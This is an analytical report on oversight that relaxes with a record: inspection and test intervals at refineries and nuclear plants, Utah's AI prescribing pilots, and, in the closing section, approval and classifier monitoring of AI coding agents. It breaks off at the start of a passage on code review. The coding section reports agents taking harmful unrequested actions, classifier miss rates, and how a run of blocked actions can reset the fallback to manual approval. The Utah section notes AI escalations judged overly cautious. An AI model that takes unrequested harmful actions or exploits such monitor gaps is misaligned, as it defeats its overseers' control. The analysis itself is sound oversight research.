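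The broader defence of RBI is that it works. Kaley, who works for the reliability company Pinnacle and was involved in API's programme, writes that using risk to guide inspection has greatly reduced leaks from fixed equipment over 30 years. She says it has often cut costs too, by eliminating unnecessary inspections and replacing some internal ones with external checks. Both effects are plausible, because a plant that stops opening low-risk vessels can spend more time on dangerous ones. But she notes that US process safety rules arrived at about the time the project began, so regulation could explain part of any fall in leaks since then.

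Kaley acknowledges that unexpected leaks continue, and wants API to replace the semi-quantitative method in API RP 581 with a fully quantitative one that uses modern computing and AI. Such a model might have shown that Chevron's readings came mostly from elbows. But it could have used the 2002 measurement only if someone had entered it in the corrosion records, and the refinery would still have had to let the result change what the planning group approved.

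## Nuclear plants: intervals that lengthen on success and shorten on failure

Two programs at US nuclear plants use test results to help decide when the next test is due. Their rules are firmer than those at Chevron's refinery, where a planning group could refuse an inspection that the company's metallurgists had recommended. One program covers leak tests of the containment, the airtight building around a reactor. The other covers routine tests of safety equipment such as emergency pumps.

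### Leak tests of the containment

The containment building must keep radioactive gas from escaping after an accident. Appendix J to Part 50 of the federal nuclear rules requires three types of leak test. In a Type A test, the plant pressurises the whole building and measures how fast it leaks. Type B tests cover seals and openings in the wall, and Type C tests cover the valves that close off pipes running through the wall.

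The original requirements, now called Option A, set a fixed schedule of three Type A tests every ten years, with more frequent tests after two failures in a row (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission [NRC], 1985). In 1995 the NRC added Option B, which lets a plant with a good record test less often. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), sets out the details in its guide NEI 94-01. Revision 2 of the guide (Butler, 2007) gives the starting intervals and the record a plant needs to test less often. The table also includes a later change for valves.

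| Test | Starting interval | Record needed | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, whole building | 48 months | Two passes in a row, at least 24 months apart | 10 years from 1995, 15 years from 2008 |
| Type B, seals and openings | 30 months | Two passes in a row | 120 months |
| Type B, airlocks | 30 months | No extension allowed | 30 months |
| Type C, valves | 30 months | Two passes in a row | 60 months from 1995, 75 months from 2012 |

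A valve moves between intervals as follows:

```
30 months,  --pass-->  30 months,  --pass-->  up to 75 months
no passes              one pass               (stays while it passes)
    ^                      |                         |
    +--------fail----------+-----------fail----------+
```

One failure ends the relaxation, as a rejected lot does under ISO's reduced inspection. The plant must find the cause and correct it, and the valve then needs two more passes to regain a longer interval, which takes about five years at the 30-month interval. If the whole building fails a Type A test, the plant must pass a new one before it restarts the reactor and another within 48 months. It can then return to the 15-year interval. That recovery rule is fairly lenient, because a pass straight after a repair shows mainly that the repair worked.

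A valve fails its test if it leaks more than its "administrative limit", which the plant sets low enough to reveal deterioration long before the valve stops sealing. An early warning is therefore enough to shorten the test interval. A plant could set the limit too high, but it has to document the limit before the test and follow an engineering standard in setting it.

Staff must test a valve before any repair or adjustment that could affect its leakage. Otherwise the record would reflect the quality of repairs instead of how well valves last. A replacement valve starts with a 30-month test interval, whatever the old valve's record.

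### What two passes prove

Two passes tell us very little about one valve, whose chance of failing a test could still be as high as 78% by the exact formula behind the rule of three. Suppose a valve has a 30% chance of failing each test, whatever the interval, and repairs never improve it. It will pass two tests in a row 49% of the time, so in the long run about half of its intervals will be extended. Because these last longer, the valve will spend about 71% of its time on them.

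Option B therefore depends on plants correcting the causes of failures, and on evidence from the whole industry. Butler reports that few Type A tests had found excessive leakage, and that the leakage in those cases was only slightly over the limit. Tests of individual seals and valves had found almost all leaks. Industry surveys in 2001 and 2007 found no leak that could have caused a large early release of radioactivity. An NRC study from the 1990s found that longer intervals slightly raised the public's potential radiation dose but cut the dose to workers by at least ten times as much.

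The main risk is a leak that only a Type A test can find. Such a leak would go unnoticed for 20 months on average with three tests in ten years, and for seven and a half years with one test in 15 years. Plants on the 15-year interval therefore have to examine the containment's accessible surfaces before each Type A test and during at least three other shutdowns between tests. If they find a hole corroded through the steel liner, for example, they add its leakage to the last test result, and a total above the limit ends the extended interval.

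### How the limit grew

In 1995 the NRC described its limits of ten years for the building and five for valves as "a cautious, evolutionary approach" while data accumulated. By September 2012, 75 reactors had permission to exceed the general limit with a single 15-year interval, according to *Certification of the Minutes of the ACRS Regulatory Policies & Practices Subcommittee* (Banks and Shack, 2012), the record of a meeting of the NRC's safety advisers. NRC staff told the meeting that some plants had asked for another three to 15 months, often without proper justification.

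Seventeen years after Option B began, the advisers asked for test results from the extended intervals. One also questioned why the industry's risk study had dropped the highest and lowest leakage data points. An earlier NRC review, *Regulatory Effectiveness Assessment of Option B of Appendix J* (Kauffman, 2003), had assessed whether Option B was working. But Kauffman finished the manuscript in November 2002, before any ten-year interval begun under Option B could have ended.

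Later guidance can also omit the conditions attached to an extension. In *Request Revision to Topical Report NEI 94-01, Revision 3-A* (2013), NRC objected that the industry's latest guide left out the conditions on which the agency had approved 15-year intervals, and refused to endorse the guide until NEI corrected the omission. NRC's *Performance-Based Containment Leak-Test Program* (2023) eventually endorsed Revision 3-A, subject to the agency's own list of positions.

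### Taking test intervals out of the licence

A nuclear plant's licence lists the tests that its safety equipment needs, and it used to fix the interval for each one. A notice in the Federal Register (2009) describes a change that moves most time-based intervals into a program run by the plant. The tests themselves stay in the licence. The plant can then change an interval without asking the NRC, provided it follows NEI 04-10, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Risk-Informed Technical Specifications Initiative 5b* (2007). The main steps are:

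1. The plant normally chooses the next standard interval, for example quarterly instead of monthly. For a bigger jump, it considers moving in phases.
2. Engineers calculate how much the change would add to the plant's risk, then repeat the calculation with the equipment's failure rate tripled.
3. A panel of plant managers and specialists considers the result, along with test history, the manufacturer's advice and industry codes. It approves or rejects the change, and sets the schedule for any phases.
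4. The plant monitors the equipment. After a failed test, staff assess whether the longer interval contributed. If it did, the panel must restore the previous interval.

To extend the same interval again, a plant needs three passes in a row if the interval is six months or less, or two if it is longer. The plant doesn't need these passes for phases the panel approved in advance, so it could make several increases with less evidence than if it had proposed each one separately.

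The risk calculation uses a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the probabilities of equipment failure and human error to estimate how often serious accidents would happen. The limits apply to damage to the reactor core and a large early release of radioactivity.

| Outcome | Most that one change may add | Most that all changes may add | Highest total for the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
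| Core damage | 1 in 1 million years | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years |
| Large early release | 1 in 10 million years | 1 in 1 million years | 1 in 100,000 years |

### The trade-off in testing a standby pump

Like an aircraft's backup valve, an idle emergency pump can have a hidden failure, and the same formula applies. With λ failures per hour and a test every T hours, the pump is broken without anyone knowing for an average share λT / 2 of the time. If each test also takes the pump out of service for d hours, that adds d / T to the share of time it is unavailable. Longer intervals increase the first term and reduce the second.

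Suppose the pump fails once in 200,000 hours and each test takes it out of service for four hours.

| Share of time unavailable | Monthly test (730 hours) | Quarterly test (2,190 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Broken without anyone knowing | 0.18% | 0.55% |
| Out of service for the test | 0.55% | 0.18% |
| Total | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Total if the failure rate is three times as high | 1.10% | 1.83% |

The pump is equally available with monthly or quarterly testing, so the plant could drop two tests in three without reducing safety. The best interval is between the two, at √(2d/λ), or about 1,265 hours. But the case for quarterly testing depends on knowing the failure rate. If the true rate is three times as high, quarterly testing makes the pump unavailable for two-thirds more time than monthly testing does.

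Each test also wears the pump, because starting it stresses the motor and bearings. Testing less often reduces failures from this wear, but failures that develop while the pump is idle go unnoticed for longer. The Nuclear Energy Institute requires engineers to treat every failure as one that developed during idle time unless data or analysis justify separating the two kinds. This assumption is cautious because it makes a longer interval look as risky as possible. But some tests also help maintain equipment by spreading lubricant or cleaning electrical contacts. A pump that relies on such tests might fail more often once the plant tests it less, and the old failure rate would then be too low.

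### Shared causes and thin records

Plants usually have a backup for an important pump, but the same fault can disable both. If two of these pumps are tested quarterly on the same day, both would be broken by coincidence about 0.004% of the time. If one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, such as the wrong grease, shared failures add about 0.027%, nearly seven times as much. The Nuclear Energy Institute's method therefore normally raises the probability of shared failures in proportion to the other idle-time failures. Testing the two pumps at evenly spaced times roughly halves the contribution from shared causes, provided staff check the second pump whenever the first fails.

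The engineers must estimate how often shared failures occur, but one plant rarely sees enough of them to rely on its own records. Even ordinary failures are rare. The example pump has about a 1.1% chance of failing a quarterly test. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is no higher, the plant would need about 274 clean tests, or 68 years of testing one pump. A pump with triple the failure rate would still pass three quarterly tests in a row about 90% of the time, compared with 97% for the example pump. The three required passes are therefore little evidence that a pump has the lower failure rate, and the decision rests mostly on the risk model and on data from similar equipment.

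Tripling the failure rate in a sensitivity test is a sensible response to this uncertainty, but it does not set a firm limit. If a change meets the limits in the ordinary calculation but not in the tripled one, the panel can still approve it for other reasons, for example by arguing that less downtime for testing offsets the added risk. The running total of risk also omits changes that engineers assessed only qualitatively or with a rough upper estimate. Such an estimate must stay below one added core damage event in 10 million years. Twenty changes just under that threshold could together add almost twice the risk allowed for a single fully modelled change, and none of it would appear in the total.

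Few results are available from after plants lengthen their intervals, and the Nuclear Energy Institute warns that statistically meaningful data could take several years to collect. The NRC approved the program at the Callaway plant in Missouri in July 2011. Li and Billings report in *Surveillance Frequency Control Program Implementing Insights* that the plant had put only two longer intervals into effect by December 2017. Callaway didn't lengthen all its intervals once it was allowed to set them, but two extensions at one plant are too few to show whether the method is safe.

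### The NRC's own inspections in 2025 and 2026

The NRC has relaxed its own inspections of nuclear plants. On 25 March 2026, the Commission approved changes to its baseline inspections, the minimum that every operating plant receives (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). A 175-hour engineering inspection will take place every three years instead of every year. An inspection of how plants find and correct their own problems will also move to every three years, with two fewer inspectors and a narrower scope.

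The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that security inspections are also being cut, from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, with cybersecurity inspections every three years instead of every two. Together with measures from 2025, the changes reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

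These decisions rest on both performance and policy. The NRC points to improved performance across the industry since 2000, and the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* quotes its conclusion that some inspections took a lot of effort but produced very few findings. The agency also cites new technology, the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and Executive Order 14300 of May 2025. According to an NRC staff paper, the order directs the agency to revise its oversight to "reduce unnecessary burdens". Good performance makes some reduction reasonable, but policy seems to have driven the timing. Unlike under Option B, no plant had to earn the lighter schedule with its own record.

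The March decision didn't change how often plants must test their equipment. CustomsMobile's *Appendix J to Part 50*, a copy of the rules checked in August 2026, still contains both options. However, Herrera's memo refers to forthcoming rules under the executive order that will affect Part 50.

The less frequent inspection of corrective action matters for both testing programs because both rely on plants to find out why a test failed. At least two resident inspectors will remain at each operating plant. An NRC inspection procedure (2026) advises inspectors to consider reviewing tests whose intervals the plant has changed.

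The Commission asked for a review of the engineering inspections two years after the new schedule starts. It also said staff could adjust the program again after "a significant decline in safety performance", but Herrera's memo gives no figure for such a decline. The same decision changed how serious a problem must be to count as a finding. If fewer problems now qualify, findings will fall even at plants whose performance hasn't changed.

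## Utah's AI prescribing pilots: physician review that falls in stages

Utah plans to relax physicians' review of an AI system that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system belongs to Doctronic, a health technology company. The review falls after a set number of patients, and the written terms set no score that the system must reach, whereas valves at nuclear plants get longer test intervals only after good results.

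Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to let companies test AI in regulated work. The office can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time, but the agency that regulates the industry must also sign, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For prescriptions, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains Doctronic's terms. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties signed it in October 2025, and the pilot started in January 2026.

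A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, an electronic record of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it sends a refill of 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. It passes unclear or complicated cases to a physician, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician. The AI may renew 192 drugs, from vitamin D to the blood thinner apixaban. It may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

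### Approval first, then later review, then a sample

In October 2026 Utah added a similar pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments. The table compares the stages of the two pilots. Nolla's stages come from Sunil (2026), *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, and Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

| What physicians do | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla Health, acne |
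|---|---|---|
| Approve every prescription before the AI issues it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Review a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

When physicians move from approving prescriptions in advance to reviewing them afterward, they still see every decision, so the state loses no evidence. But a patient may already have taken the drug by the time a physician finds a mistake. Moving to sampling also reduces the evidence, because physicians then see only some of the decisions. The order is sensible because physicians still check every decision when the AI first acts alone.

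The Doctronic agreement calls for a "structured" sample, which need not be random, though the state has since described it as random. The agreement also sets no minimum number of reviews, so if the AI renewed 50 prescriptions a month, a 5% sample would be two or three.

Two published accounts differ from the signed agreement. Medical Economics (2026) and *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, report that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Dinsmore adds that they then check a random sample of about 10%. The agreement counts 250 patients in total and requires review of every decision for the next 1,000 before any sampling. The agreement is the binding document, and the state's own account from April 2026 also has three stages. Dinsmore probably took the 10% from the top of the agreement's 5–10% sampling range and left out the middle stage.

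The difference matters because the agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. Counting 250 renewals in each class would require 2,250 approvals instead of 250.

### The first results

In May 2026 Utah published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for example when the patient needed new lab tests. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information in the other 9%. Agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious.

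Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the sample as small. The pilot was still in its approval stage, so the results cover at most 250 patients unless the state had extended that stage. With 250 cases, physicians would have disagreed with about 16 of 180 recommended renewals. Given sampling error alone, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 95%.

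Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. The agreement refers to providers "employed or contracted" by the company, so Doctronic presumably paid them. They may have been fair, but Doctronic benefits from a high agreement rate. If the second physician saw only the disagreements, the second review could only raise that rate. A fair test would also include some of the renewals that the first physician had approved.

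A more serious limitation is that the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so their agreement with the AI is weak evidence that nothing relevant was missing. Suppose a patient has recently developed kidney disease and doesn't mention it. The AI recommends renewal, the physician reads the same interview and agrees, and the case counts as a success. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists facts that a full health record may contain and Surescripts may not, including laboratory results, new diagnoses, and notes that another doctor has stopped the drug.

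The State of Utah told a licensing board in slides that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The comparison is useful because no system could agree with every physician if physicians disagree among themselves. But the AI could still make rarer and more dangerous mistakes than a physician would at the same rate of disagreement. The state described the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild and presented the AI's excess caution as a good thing. Needless escalations are a drawback for Doctronic, though, because each one takes up a physician's time. If the company tuned the AI to escalate less, the old agreement rate would no longer apply.

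About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, reported no serious safety incidents. An outside team that tried to break the system had found potential weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The state has since started an independent evaluation that includes checking the data Doctronic reports.

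After the May results, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its approval stage. If at most 250 patients used the system in five months, the next 1,000 would take at least 20 months at the same pace. The agreement ran for 12 months from 24 October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to a year. It is unclear whether Utah extended it. Even with a full extension, the pilot would end before sampling began unless many more patients used the system.

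### What 250 patients can show

Physicians who check 250 patients should find any common fault. If the AI failed to ask about allergies in one interview in 20, they would see about a dozen cases. But a rare harm may not occur among 250 patients. If they saw no serious harm, the rule of three would still put the upper bound on its rate at 1.2%, or about one patient in 83. The table gives the chance of seeing no serious harm, assuming that the physicians would recognise every case.

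| True rate of serious harm | No case among 250 patients | No case among 1,250 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 88% |

A rate of one in 1,000 would be alarming for routine refills, but the approval stage would probably not reveal it. The evidence from all 1,250 patients would be stronger, but still too weak to rule out that rate.

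The bound also treats all patients as one group, although the AI's mistakes may depend on the drug. With 192 drugs and one renewal each, 250 patients average 1.3 cases per drug, and common drugs such as statins will probably account for many of those cases. A drug that makes up one renewal in 500 has a 61% chance of not appearing at all. If five patients renew a particular blood thinner without a problem, up to 45% of such renewals could still be wrong.

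Requiring 250 approvals in each class, as the press described, would give a bound of 1.2% for each class, but it would take much longer for uncommon drugs. If blood thinners and related drugs made up 3% of renewals, physicians would have to approve them until the AI had handled about 8,300 renewals of all kinds. That delay seems reasonable, because physicians could stop approving the common, safer classes much earlier.

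Some harm would not show up in these reviews, because physicians judge whether a renewal was appropriate, and a patient may suffer a bleed or kidney damage weeks later. Doctronic has to report any adverse outcome it learns of, but a patient who goes to hospital may never tell the company.

### A count without a pass mark

The agreement requires Doctronic to report several benchmarks, none of which has a pass mark. In the approval stage, they are the share of requests that the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Later benchmarks include how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, customer satisfaction, and speed. The approval rate is a poor measure of safety, because it would rise if the AI became less careful.

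The agreement therefore differs from the older switching rules in what it requires before checking falls and in what brings the checking back.

| Scheme | Record needed for less checking | What brings stricter checking back |
|---|---|---|
| ISO's reduced inspection | At least ten good lots | One rejected lot, among other events |
| Valves in a nuclear containment | Two passes in a row | One failed test |
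| Doctronic's agreement | 250 patients, then 1,000 more, with no pass mark | A decision by the state |

Continuous sampling would require an unbroken run of good items. If each disagreement with a physician counted as a bad item, a system with 91% agreement would have less than a 1% chance of getting even 50 good renewals in a row. That standard would be too strict, since a physician who asks for a blood test has not necessarily found an error. But Utah hasn't published another definition of an error, or the number of errors it would accept.

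The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds a condition that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in the approval stage before the next stage begins. The state therefore has to decide whether Doctronic has met this condition, as well as count patients. But unlike ISO's responsible authority, it has no minimum score to apply. As written, the condition would let Utah accept 91% agreement or insist on 99%.

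Utah had some excuse for not setting a pass mark in 2025, when nobody knew how often physicians would disagree with the AI or with each other. The state now has figures for both, so it could set one before it lets Doctronic move to the next stage.

If Doctronic fails to meet an obligation, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void if the plan is inadequate. The office can also require new safeguards, or end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Officials could presumably use these powers to return the pilot to full physician approval, but they would have to notice the problem, agree that it was serious, and overrule a company they had been working with. Since the benchmarks have no pass marks, a low score may not breach the agreement.

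The agreement also allows the AI to change without a new approval stage. Doctronic plans to use clinical outcomes in the AI's training and to update its guidelines regularly. By its 1,250th patient, Doctronic could be using a very different system from the one physicians approved at the start. Nothing in the agreement would restart Doctronic's count after such a change, whereas replacing a nuclear plant's valve restarts the valve's record.

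### The Medical Licensing Board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the board that advises Utah on licensing doctors signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment of doses, side effects and new drug interactions, and that without it patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that the state had not consulted the board.

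State officials refused the next day, replying that physicians were reviewing every refill, so the pilot already met the standard of care. Several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and the state had adopted many of their changes. The officials claimed "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks, and they invited the board to review the results with them. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that physicians would remain involved throughout (*Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*).

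The state had a good reason not to suspend the pilot that week, but that reason applies only while physicians approve every refill. The state medical board objects mainly to the stages after that. The agreement already included a promise to share benchmark results with the board, so its members should have at least some evidence when officials decide whether to move to the next stage.

Part of the dispute is about how careful ordinary refills are. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of AI Policy noted that busy clinics often approve renewals from a queue with little review of recent tests. Utah pharmacists can also give an emergency refill of some drugs without asking the prescriber. Requiring Doctronic to see a full health record would therefore hold the AI to a higher standard than some existing services. But the office conceded that emergency doctors and pharmacists often have other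 information, such as an examination or an in-person conversation, and that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic handles.

Other physicians have taken positions between suspension and approval. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians, related specialists and medical students, wrote to the licensing board in June to express concern and urge it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania said that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. According to Sunil, Bressman and other experts do not necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a more favourable article in JAMA Health Forum,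 credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards, including the initial physician review. That review helps protect the first 250 patients, but it protects later patients only if the state uses the results to decide what happens next.

### Stricter terms for riskier drugs

After the board's letter, the office proposed changes to the pilot. On a patient's first or second visit, Doctronic would have to recommend either sharing a full health record or having a free video appointment with a clinician. Patients could refuse both, but Doctronic would record why. The office rejected a firm requirement because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and many of them might lose access to the service.

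It proposed firmer rules for some drugs:

- Doctronic would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.
- Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI would ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned surgery. Any worrying answer would send the case to a physician.
- Patients on those blood thinners would start with a 30-day refill, see a physician at about day 90, and have a physician review twice a year after that. They would also need current laboratory results.
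- The AI could no longer renew short courses of steroids by itself, and long-term users of prednisone would see a physician at day 60 and every three months afterwards.

These rules would guarantee some physician contact for the riskier drugs even when physicians check only 5% of renewals overall, much as the sampling standards treat critical defects separately. The state's slides list one removed drug and improved requirements for health records and continuity of care.

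Metformin and statins are on the drug list, and the office's memorandum gives both as examples of drugs for which laboratory results are relevant. This weakens the office's argument, in the same memorandum, that a health record need not be required because the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. If the AI can't see a patient's laboratory results, the physician who reviews its work may not see them either.

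The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for medical malpractice and capped some claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. A company that pays for its AI's mistakes has a stronger reason to find them once physician review is reduced.

### Nolla Health's acne pilot

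Nolla's pilot was one of three that Utah announced in early October 2026. The other two cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually provide care without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026).

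Nolla's app photographs the patient's face, collects a medical history and scores the acne's severity. It can prescribe only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. Unlike Doctronic's AI, it makes the first decision to treat, so there is no earlier prescription to show that a doctor thought the drug suitable. But a cream is usually less dangerous than a blood thinner, which makes a shorter approval stage easier to defend. If the first 100 patients were treated without a serious mistake, the upper bound on the rate of serious mistakes would be about 3%. After 500 such patients, it would be about 0.6%.

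The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) addresses two of the problems in the Doctronic pilot from the start. Nolla may not use its terms of service to limit its liability for harm, and it can share patient data with outside auditors whom the office has vetted to check its results. But the state has less freedom to change Nolla's safety plan than Doctronic's, which the office's director can amend in writing after consulting the licensing division. Every party, including Nolla, must sign any change to Nolla's plan, so the company could refuse an amendment that restored stricter review.

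## AI coding agents: approval that loosens by habit and by policy

An AI coding agent edits files, runs tests and executes other commands for a programmer. The programmer can approve each action before the agent takes it, and a colleague can review the finished code before it goes into the product. These are the two main checks on the agent's work, and both loosened during 2026, partly because users tired of approving actions and partly because companies wrote rules that require less review.

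### How users stop approving

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Manual mode in which it asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to *Choose a permission mode*. Manual mode was the default until August 2026. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files and connections it can use. It must also stop and ask for approval before certain actions, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

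Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Many users also turn off some or all of these requests. By June, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Many of these rules allow every Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rule among a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI.

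This is close to informal drift, although a user who clicks "don't ask again" does make a decision, often in the middle of a task.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best data on how approval changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen gradually to over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns at around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

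Anthropic took these figures from interactive sessions on accounts opened after 19 September 2025. A user who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it, so the rise doesn't show how much any one person's habits changed. Anthropic also points out that manual approval was the default for new users, so some of the change may just be people adjusting their settings.

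The study can't show whether the agent had earned this trust, because it doesn't report how often automatically approved actions did harm. Users might have switched to automatic approval because the agent did good work or because its requests annoyed them, and the data would look the same. The best sign that trust followed performance comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees are not typical users.

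### Monitoring instead of approving

Anthropic responds to worries about automatic approval by saying that experienced users have changed how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company therefore opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, and argues that people need to be able to monitor and intervene effectively.

The rise in interruptions supports this view, as does other evidence that users pay attention to more than permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a dataset of coding sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code remained in the saved version. Many people evidently judge the plan and the result but skip the steps in between.

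Some users are also better able than others to notice trouble. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions, in which the agent took about 12 actions per instruction for experts in the task and five for novices. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. Giving the agent more freedom thus went along with better results. But the study of autonomy measured how long people had used the tool, which is different from how well they knew the task.

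Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of monitoring. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted to give missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If experienced users interrupt for these reasons in the same proportions, they give context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

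Monitoring works only if someone is watching and can stop the action in time. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, though, an agent that takes 250 actions unwatched would take about two that can't be undone.

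### Classifiers that stand in for the user

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026 and began making the default in August, replaces most approval requests with an automatic check. Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Other actions, such as most shell commands, go to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each one. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest permission rules, such as one that allows every Python program to run, so it restores a check that many users had removed.

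The classifier works in two stages. In Anthropic's tests, a fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first one flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history.

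In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. By August it had evidence that few people review that carefully. In a test with planted dangerous commands, auto mode's classifier blocked 89%, while paid testers caught 13.6%. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

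In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. False alarms will rarely trigger this, since 20 of them would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average. But only actions the classifier blocks count toward these limits. If an agent attempts three dangerous actions in a row and the classifier has an 83% chance of catching each, it will block all three only 57% of the time. Otherwise at least one gets through and resets the count of consecutive blocks.

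Anthropic also had an AI model grade sessions from real use in May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This favours auto mode, but users chose their own mode, and a sample of flagged sessions can't reveal harm that the safety systems missed.

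OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, called Auto-review, has a second AI agent review requests to leave the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The second agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so it asked the user three times instead of 720. In tests with invented cases of an agent exceeding its instructions, the second agent caught 90.3% of them.

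OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and the sandbox's limits do stay the same. But the share of these requests that a human examines falls from 100% to about 0.4%. Trębacz and colleagues stop a session after repeated refusals and monitor approval rates, user overrides and the results of attack tests. They don't mention checking a random sample of the approved actions, though any missed dangers would be among those actions.

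### Code changes that merge without a human reviewer

Software companies have usually required a second engineer to approve each code change before it merges into the shared code. Agents now produce changes faster than engineers can read them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents.

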